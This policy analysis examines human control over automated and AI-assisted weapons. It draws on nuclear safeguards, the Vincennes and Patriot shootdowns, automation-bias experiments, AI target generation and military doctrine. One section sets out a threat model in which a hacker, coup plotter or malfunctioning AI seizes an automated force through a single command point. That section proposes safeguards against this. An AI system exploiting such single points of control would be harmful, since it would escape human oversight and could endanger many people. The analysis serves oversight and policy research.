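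The permissive action links described earlier are coded locks that protect against thieves and crews acting alone, and some versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. But once leaders release the code, the locks add no protection against a bad decision. A drone could have a similar lock, but an army with thousands of drones would have to distribute thousands of codes and replace any that an enemy captured.

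The two-person rule prevents anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Each person must know the procedure well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers turn keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both, and a launch ordinarily also needs a command from a second centre. A Phalanx crew could not apply this rule to each shot, but switching on the automatic mode could require two people.

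Two computer programs might not provide the same protection as two people. If both programs run the same model, they may make the same errors, just as two warning sensors lose their independence when one AI model processes both feeds.

Authentication lets the recipient of an order check that it is genuine. Nuclear crews compare codes in the message with codes kept in a safe. For an automated weapon, headquarters could attach a digital signature made with a secret key, and the weapon would reject any order whose signature did not match. The order should also contain a time and a serial number, so that the weapon can reject a valid order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

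Authentication takes a computer a fraction of a second, so it is the nuclear safeguard easiest to apply to fast weapons. Shanahan lists "timely" and "secure" among the American requirements for nuclear command. Dual control is much harder to reconcile with both requirements when an attack leaves only seconds to respond.

### Could one order move a whole automated force?

If machines obey every authenticated order, they will carry out an unlawful order from the top of the chain of command as reliably as a lawful one.

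Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, that replacing subordinates with machines removes a source of resistance to orders. Today, senior officers give broad orders, and each level below makes them more specific. Subordinates normally obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. If every level below the commander is automated, a hacker, an insider planning a coup or a malfunctioning AI system could take over the entire force by controlling one point. The danger begins well before full automation, because it grows as fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

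Human refusal makes it hard to use a whole army for a coup but does not reliably prevent one. Suppose ten brigade commanders receive an unlawful order, and each independently has a 30% chance of refusing it. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, but the chance that at least three obey is more than 99%. According to a summary of *AI-enabled coups* on the Effective Altruism Forum, past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening. The value of refusal therefore depends on the refusing units also being willing to resist.

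Torges's claim that no single illegal order can cause catastrophe in today's militaries is somewhat too strong. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. Officers could refuse an illegal order, but they would have only minutes to recognise that it was illegal.

He proposes three groups of safeguards. One, integrity of command, uses authentication and protected command systems to ensure that machines act only on genuine orders. Another, containment, limits how much of the force any one part of the command network can reach. If each command node controls at most 5% of an army's drones, a hacker who takes over one node gets no more than 5%, unless all the nodes run software with the same flaw. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which would reduce that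 shared weakness but cost more and make the systems less compatible.

Soundness of command is a check on the person giving genuine orders. A second authority might have to consent before a large part of the force moves, or machines lower in the chain of command might refuse orders that fail a narrow test of legality. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that without such a check, nobody will be left to refuse or slow unlawful orders as AI replaces officials.

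Commanders have good reason to want integrity and containment because both protect their control from enemies and faulty machines. They are likely to resist soundness because it limits what they can order. Torges points out that their agreement is usually needed to adopt it. Some of their objections would be reasonable. A machine could misread a lawful order as unlawful during a battle, an enemy could feed it false information to make it refuse, and whoever wrote the legality test would have considerable power over the force.

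Requiring a second person's consent avoids most of these problems and need not slow defence. The rule could exempt self-defence within a fixed zone and apply only to attacks above a certain size. Such attacks normally take hours or days to prepare, so a few minutes for a second signature would make little difference to response time. The commander would still lose the power to act alone, so even a very fast approval procedure might not overcome the resistance.

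## Can a supervisor exercise real control under time pressure?

A second person's consent protects against a bad order only if that person can recognise the order as bad and stop it in time. The same applies to an operator who approves or vetoes individual shots. Su and colleagues find that international debates about human control emphasise accountability, judgement and the capacity to intervene, but that states interpret these ideas very differently.

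In practice, a supervisor can change the outcome only when four conditions hold at once. They need information from a source that does not depend on the machine's conclusion, such as a second radar or a radio call to the aircraft. They need to know where the machine tends to fail. They need time to check, decide and stop the weapon. They also need authority to refuse without risking a penalty. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

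Deadlines weaken more than the third condition. Shanahan warns that time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Penalties for delay can also push people to hurry. American warning crews reportedly lost their posts for taking too long.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The main official account is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Its investigators could use the ship's data tapes to compare what the consoles displayed with what the crew remembered, but they did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

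The ship was fighting Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport Iran's military also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the captain was turning hard to keep the other pointed at the boats. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around 4 July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas.

The crew used IFF (identification friend or foe), a system that sends a challenge, which an aircraft's equipment answers automatically with a code. One operator received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left his equipment's range setting on the airport instead of moving it along with the airliner, so he may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He received the code only once, but he announced an F-14, and most of the team accepted the identification.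 One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

| Time before the decision to fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 min 5 s | The ship detects the airliner |
| About 4 min | The captain learns of a possible threat |
| About 3 min | He has permission to fire at 20 miles, but holds off |
| Less than 1 min | The aircraft nears 10 miles and he has to choose |
| 20–30 s | A crew member first reports that it is descending |

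The report of a descent was false. The crew member's own console would have shown the aircraft climbing steadily, and the investigators could not fully explain the error. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an event reject information that does not fit it. The captain's main adviser on air threats passed the report on without looking at the console in front of him, and later said of his colleagues, "I had no reason to doubt them."

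Two senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have settled the matter, because the aircraft was approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack even while climbing. Crowe's argument is plausible, but an airliner whose crew was not monitoring the emergency frequency would have looked much the same, so the captain could have learned little from the evidence he had.

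The crew misread or ignored correct measurements from the ship's Aegis combat system, but they did not overrule a correct identification of the aircraft. Crowe wrote that the sensors had collected accurate data but that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft. The official inquiry does not support the account in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), in which Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

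### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The first error came from Patriot's software, which, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery.

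The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado matched the criteria when it began its descent. It also failed to answer the battery's IFF challenge, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

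The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had very little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay with another battery. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. They followed their rules of engagement. The British inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

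Eleven days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the software classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically, as it would need to during a heavy missile attack. But in 30 days of fighting there were only nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

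Patriot fired at only 11 targets in total, and two of them were friendly aircraft. That is 18%, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure for the share of engagements that hit friendly aircraft. Across all 41,000 sorties, two shootdowns is a rate of about one in 20,000, but a crew seeing a threat symbol should have been much more doubtful than that rate would suggest. The same effect makes most peacetime nuclear alarms false.

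Some operators may also have lost some of the skills they needed. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) quotes an Army briefing which stated that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills needed to keep track of the wider air picture had "atrophied".

### Why one remedy does not fit both

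| Condition | *Vincennes* | Patriot and the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Independent information | On the consoles, but the captain's adviser did not check it | Mostly missing, because of weak links and missing codes |
| Knowing the limits | The team treated one IFF reply as settling the aircraft's identity | The Army had taught the crew to trust the software |
| Time | Less than a minute for the final choice | About a minute |
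| Authority to refuse | The captain could hold fire, and did so at first | The rules permitted firing, and training encouraged it |

Telling crews to rely more on the machine might have saved the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down, since the displayed altitude was correct, but it would have made the Patriot crew even readier to fire. Telling crews to question the machine would have been sensible in Kuwait, but it could have given the frightened team on the *Vincennes* another reason to ignore the consoles.

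The crew of the *Vincennes* needed better displays and a habit of checking spoken reports against the data. Crowe wanted the ship's large screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so that commanders would not have to look back and forth between displays. Patriot needed narrower criteria, working IFF and links to other radars. The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator oversight and control, but that would have achieved little without the other changes, because operators would have had no other source of information to check a wrong symbol against.

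Some of the error also came from rules set before either crew saw a target. American forces in the Gulf were ordered to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", a practice Crist undertook to correct. Patriot's software had a similar effect because its criteria for identifying a missile were broad.

### Experiments on trusting advice

Accident inquiries cover a few unusual cases, so they cannot show how often people follow bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on this question with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was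 right and whether the adviser had finished its testing and training. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. A short introductory course on AI might therefore make some operators trust AI more than they should.

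Participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But these rounds combined time pressure with more hidden features, so the experiment cannot show how much of the increase came from the deadline. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to listen to it, since they had identified an average of only 2.65 out of five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 2.5.

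Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all cases counted | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| The same, as a share of cases with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
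| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all cases | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers suggest that military training and education about AI may explain this, although they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, and someone who can identify an aircraft unaided needs advice less. The difference remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The two surveys also took place three years apart.

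The 45% figure, which makes too little trust look even more common than too much, is doubtful. The paper describes its cases as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the number of cases, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice was included. If so, someone who answered correctly and kept that answer when the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice, and the true rate of distrust could be much lower.

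Distrust is still a problem. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people trusted a normally reliable system less after it failed once. An air defence crew that has seen several false alarms may hesitate when a real missile arrives.

In the West Point comparison, neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. The cadets changed theirs in 6.5% of rounds with an AI and 6.1% of rounds with a human. This suggests that the problem is partly about advice in general, as it was on the *Vincennes*, where the captain's adviser trusted colleagues more than a screen.

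These experiments measured only what people do with a machine's advice, not whether they notice a threat the machine has missed. Nobody's life depended on the answers, and the cadets had not yet served as officers. Most importantly for time pressure, the researchers limited the time for the first identification but did not test how a deadline changes the review of a machine's advice. The results are evidence that training and skill may matter, but weaker evidence of how often a real crew would be wrong.

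### More tracks than checks

A well-trained supervisor can still run out of time. If T seconds are available and each check takes c seconds, one operator can complete at most T/c checks, rounded down. A fast sea-skimming missile may be visible for 28 seconds before it arrives. If each check takes 10 seconds, the operator can review at most two tracks.

If eight tracks appear together and the supervisor can check only two, the other six go unchecked. In semi-automatic mode the ship does not fire at those six, so any real missiles among them get through. In automatic mode it fires at all six, including any that are friendly. The operating mode therefore determines what happens to most of the tracks, even though a person is supervising throughout.

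Even assuming two checks is optimistic. In the earlier example, the fixed steps of detecting, tracking and intercepting the missile left only three seconds if the missile was fast and 55 seconds if it was slow.

| Situation | Seconds for checking | Tracks checked | Unchecked out of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow missiles, after the fixed steps | 55 | 5 | 3 |
| Fast missiles, if the whole flight were available | 28 | 2 | 6 |
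| Fast missiles, after the fixed steps | 3 | 0 | 8 |

Suppose one of the eight tracks is a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile, and an operator who checks it has an 80% chance of noticing. If the operator checks two tracks at random, the chance of catching the error is 2/8 × 0.8, or 20%. Four operators with two tracks each would raise it to 80%, if they could divide the tracks without losing time. The software could also list the most doubtful tracks first, but this helps only if it rates the mislabelled track as doubtful. The Tornado met all of Patriot's criteria for a missile, so it might well have been near the bottom of the list.

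### Approving targets in Gaza and Iran

Staff who approve planned strikes usually have more than 28 seconds, because they are not responding to an incoming weapon. But they can run just as short of time if software proposes targets faster than they can check them.

Israel has used several such systems in Gaza. Arab News reported in September 2026 that analysts who once produced about 50 targets a year were reportedly producing as many as 100 a day. One person reviewing 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have just under five minutes for each, and ten people splitting them would have 48 minutes for each. The public figures do not include the number of reviewers, so we cannot tell from the rate alone whether the checks were careful.

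The most serious allegation concerns Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that reviewers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described such systems as tools for analysts and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal requirements.

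Kahn and colleagues think the account of checks lasting seconds was probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. The most important human judgement would then have come when a commander set that level, before any reviewer saw a name. If reviewers only confirmed a target's sex, as +972 reported, they could not have noticed that a man was not a militant. There is no public record of how often reviewers rejected a proposed target. That rate would be much better evidence of control than the existence of an approval step.

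Official American statements about the 2026 Iran war describe the process in general terms. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" and said they cut some work from hours or days to seconds. He also said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Kahn and colleagues, relying on press reports, name the Maven Smart System as one of the tools and describe officers receiving information in minutes instead of hours or days.

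Cooper's assurance establishes who formally decides, but not how long that person had, whether they could consult intelligence that had not passed through the same software, or how often they refused. Before the war, a 20-person unit using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If both handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller unit would be responsible for about 100 times as many, and far fewer people could notice a mistake.

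The United States has not said whether its forces used AI in the strike on the girls' school in Minab, according to Arab News, which puts the death toll at at least 168. Agahi cites the strike as an example of poorly verified AI-generated assessments, but this goes further than the public evidence. Old information, a mistaken analyst or faulty software could each put a school on a target list, and each would need a different correction. Investigators would need to know when someone last checked the building's use, what the software displayed and what the approving officer did with that information.

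Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Arab News that AI leaves humans responsible for mistakes but makes them feel less responsible, which could make them more willing to use force. The concern is reasonable, but there is no public evidence from either campaign that would test it.

### Testing the proposed remedies

A forced delay is useful if better information is likely to arrive during it. The Tornado shootdown is the strongest case for one, because a change in the aircraft's flight path would probably have corrected the software's mistake. On the *Vincennes*, the captain had already held fire past 20 miles, and the false reports of a descent reached him while he waited. A delay would have helped there only if someone had used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

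Delay is also riskier against some threats than others. A 20-second pause leaves 40 seconds of the minute the Patriot crew had, but only eight of the 28 seconds available against a fast missile. Delaying a strike on a building by an hour to check recent photographs adds very little risk, because the building will not move. Commanders could set the pause by type of target, with no pause for a missile approaching a ship and a long one for a fixed site near civilians.

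If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, both miss the same error only 4% of the time. But suppose the second reviewer agrees with the first without checking half of the time and checks properly the other half. An error then gets past both with probability 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 12%, so the second reviewer provides only half the reduction in missed errors that a fully independent one would.

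On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending, but the investigators could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. Crist found that the captain's reorganisation of the team had put an inexperienced officer in a post that should have provided a double check. A second reviewer should therefore look at the data before hearing what the first one thinks. This is rarely possible for each shot when only a few seconds are available, but it is practical for planned strikes.

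The West Point experiment gives limited support for displaying uncertainty to supervisors. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when testing was unfinished. Comparable members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Reliability labels may therefore work only for people who have learned to use them. The labels described the adviser's general record, and the experiment did not test a separate confidence score for each aircraft.

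A confidence score could have made things worse in Kuwait, because the Tornado fitted the software's description of a missile so well. The crew would have learned more from a list of what was missing, such as the IFF codes nobody had loaded and confirmation from another radar. On the *Vincennes*, a note that the F-14 label depended on a single IFF reply would have been similarly useful. Such warnings have to be brief. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

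**Drills with false outputs.** Patriot crews had not practised spotting false alarms, and a mistake that occurs once in 20,000 flights is too rare for them to learn to spot from experience. People also make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies, according to a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera.

Instructors can plant enough errors for crews to practise on, but they should mix them with correct outputs. A crew that rejects everything would catch every planted error but also let every real missile through. Instructors should therefore score both missed errors and rejected correct outputs, and use the same time limits the crew would face in combat. They also need a fair number of trials, because a crew that catches 16 of 20 planted errors could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

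Drills need separate equipment or very secure software, since test data on a live display caused the NORAD alarm of November 1979. They also have to include the consequences of refusing. After the *Vincennes* inquiry, the Pentagon announced changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, and no officer or sailor faced discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Leniency towards honest mistakes under fire can be sensible, because it encourages people to report what went wrong. But a crew that holds fire in good faith needs the same protection, or its members will learn that firing is safer for their careers.

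## What do national doctrines require?

Governments decide much of how people will control military AI before a crisis, in laws, directives and military doctrine. These rules usually name the person who may order or permit the use of force but rarely specify how much time or information that person must have.

### Who can order a nuclear launch?

The American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone's consent. Advisers may join the conference call, but none can veto the order, and the identity check confirms only who is giving it. General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2017 that he would refuse an illegal order and suggest lawful alternatives. Officers still have no way to block a lawful but unwise order.

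| State | Who can order a launch | Must anyone else agree? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | No |
| Russia | President | Unclear; the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also have command briefcases |
| China | Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping | Collective on paper; Xi's power to act alone is not public |
| Britain | Prime minister | No |
| France | President | No |
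| India | Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | The council authorises use; its voting rules are not public |
| Pakistan | National Command Authority, chaired by the prime minister | Collective on paper, with the military chiefs as members |

Formal authority over nuclear weapons may not match actual control. Pakistan's army has always had great influence over the country's nuclear weapons. A constitutional amendment of November 2025 created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, whom the prime minister must choose from the army on the recommendation of the top military officer. In Britain the gap is technical, because submarines do not need a code from the prime minister to fire. A crew acting together could therefore launch without authorization.

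NATO has a further approval process for the American bombs stored in Europe. According to the alliance, a nuclear mission needs political approval from its Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president and the British prime minister.

Requiring a second person's agreement protects against a reckless leader, but it takes time. If an American official needed three minutes to join the call, understand the warning and agree, the president's seven minutes in Blair's timeline would shrink to four. An ambiguous warning leaves only two minutes, so they would miss the deadline. A state that intends to ride out an attack has time to consult a council. A state that wants to keep the option of launching on warning could compromise by requiring agreement only when no attack is under way. The three-minute delay would then do almost no harm, and a president who ordered a first strike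 on impulse would have to persuade a second person to agree.

### What is known of pre-delegation?

The best evidence comes from the United States in the late 1950s, when President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if there was clearly no time for the president, or someone empowered to act for him, to decide. The instructions were secret, and the National Security Archive published them only in the 1990s.

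Declassified notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 show how such instructions can go wrong. President Johnson's advisers told him that if he died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response and ruled out a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Officials had written the old orders to save time, but the right response depended on who had attacked and how, which they could not know in advance. Whether any American commander holds such authority today is classified.

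India disclosed in 2003 that it had approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, but did not say who is in them. Pakistani officials have said that control stays centralised even over short-range missiles, the weapons most likely to need early release because enemy troops could overrun them. France does not publish its arrangements for the death of a president. China has described a centralised system and has disclosed no pre-delegation. Russia's Perimeter system and Britain's letters of last resort are very different forms of advance authority.

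North Korea's doctrine is the most explicit. Its nuclear law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether officers or machines would carry out the strike. The provision may be mostly a warning to anyone planning to kill Kim Jong Un, but if the arrangement is real, a lost connection during a crisis could be dangerous.

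### Promises about AI and nuclear use

In 2025, Strategic Command promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. That commitment dates from the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy. A posture review does not bind anyone outside the executive branch, and a later president can drop it.

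The Biden administration strengthened the promise in October 2024. A governance framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, the administration's main policy on military and intelligence uses of AI, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from those actions. That prohibition has probably lapsed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, rescinded Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". The replacement's public text does not mention nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex that may cover them.

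The presidential memorandum left section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 in force, because a memorandum cannot repeal a statute. In that section, Congress declared as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The wording is narrower than the posture review's because it covers the execution of an order and the validation of messages from commanders, but not the warnings and briefings a president relies on. The section is also only a statement of policy and sets no penalty.

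The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further. Its draft of the 2027 defence act, finished in June 2026, would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore comply while choosing from options that AI had drawn up, in response to an attack that AI had identified. Both chambers would have to agree to the draft before it became law.

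Other governments have made weaker or briefer commitments. Britain's 2022 Defence AI Strategy commits the government to keeping its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it uses AI. That year, France, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement close to the American formula, and in 2024 China agreed with the United States that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision for the president but does not address AI. India and Pakistan reserve it for their command authorities and have made no equally specific public pledge about AI.

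A president could glance at a machine's assessment, order a launch 30 seconds later, and still comply with almost all of these texts. Even the American wording, which also covers the people who prepare the warning, does not require that they have time to check it.

### Nuclear rules that do affect time

The deadline depends on separate policies about when a state may or must be able to fire. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against Russia among the conditions that make nuclear use possible. It also widened a related condition to include a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones once they cross the Russian border. These conditions permit but do not require a response before any explosion. They may still put more pressure on warning crews, because drones and cruise missiles are harder to count and identify than ballistic missiles.

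India's policy is to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear, biological or chemical attack on its territory or forces. If its leaders keep to this, a false warning alone gives them no reason to fire. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but this does not rule out launch on warning, since Chinese leaders could regard enemy missiles in flight as the first use.

For several years, the US Congress has used the annual defence act to bar spending on reducing the responsiveness or alert level of land-based missiles, with exceptions for maintenance, safety and security. A policy of setting the silo switches to safe would probably violate such a provision. Congress has protected both the human role in the launch decision and the readiness that leaves a few minutes to make it.

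### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule for conventional weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained at the UN that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person does not have to approve each shot, and a captain can meet the standard by writing an Aegis doctrine statement hours before a missile appears.

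The directive's most useful rule about time requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator, or else to stop or request further input from the operator. This limits how long a drone can search before a person considers the situation again, but it does not guarantee anyone a minimum time to think.

Officials must review most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before use in the field. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defense must approve each stage. The deputy defense secretary can waive this senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review.

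The exemptions cover the weapons that leave people the least time. A defence supervised by trained operators, such as the Phalanx on a ship or a missile battery at a base, does not need senior review if it protects its own site or vessel against time-critical or saturation attacks and targets objects, not people. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review and meet the human-judgment standard.

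The exemption is partly reasonable because officials in Washington cannot give operators more time during a missile attack, and navies have used such guns for decades. But people set the criteria for these weapons long before an attack, when there is plenty of time to examine them. Senior reviewers might have missed the broad criteria that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado, but the short time available in an engagement is a weak reason to review a weapon's design less thoroughly.

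Accounts differ on how much the 2023 revision changed. Horowitz, whose office led it, told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive prohibits no particular weapon. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the Pentagon meant to make autonomous weapons easier to field. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, and Breaking Defense found that a flowchart and a new working group made the process clearer without imposing major new limits. Horowitz and Klare may both be right, since a clearer process helps programmes get through review as well as helping officials stop them.

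Outsiders cannot tell how often officials stop an autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the Pentagon repeatedly declined to identify any weapon that had been or would be reviewed.

### The revision ordered in 2026

Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. The 2023 version still applies unless the Pentagon has issued a revision without releasing it, in which case nobody outside the government can say what has changed.

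The memorandum tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it asks that the update respect the chain of command but doesn't mention human judgment. But it also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. For a weapon that acts in three seconds, that definition could require a great deal or almost nothing, depending on whether corrective action must be possible before the weapon fires.

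Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was long enough to study the dangers. He asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including when a person acts on a machine's targeting recommendation. He also warned that an adversary might trigger an incident to make the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. Changing the definition of an autonomous weapon could matter more than changing the review, because a weapon outside the definition does not go through the review.

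### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has not published its revised doctrine on joint targeting, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg, whose reporters read it. A new chapter on the future discusses AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring". According to Bloomberg's account, carried by NDTV, the chapter also states that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations and shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it.

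The doctrine tells forces not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation cannot replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area.

The Pentagon official who promised a human in the loop added that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". The official's statement and the doctrine are compatible if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The official's second claim also holds only if "AI" excludes the older rule-based software that a Phalanx gun uses to select and strike targets in automatic mode.

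Doctrine guides training and purchasing, so a chapter about the future can affect current practice even though it does not authorise anyone to remove the human now. If staff expect to monitor actions a machine has begun, they may receive software and staffing levels suited to that role, and may then find it hard to return to approving each action.

### Who will apply the American rules?

The Pentagon also has six principles for responsible AI, which call for oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. They come from a 2021 memorandum and do not have the force of a directive. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well the Pentagon follows them. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*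 (2026), four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are stronger evidence. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the responsible-AI division's 10 authorised posts were filled in February and that 29 of its 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Independent testing may also suffer. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon asked to cut the budget of its operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make that office responsible for checking autonomous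 weapons in realistic conditions.

The department is meanwhile planning a much larger organisation to field the weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his reason, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". Despite the headline, the command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations.

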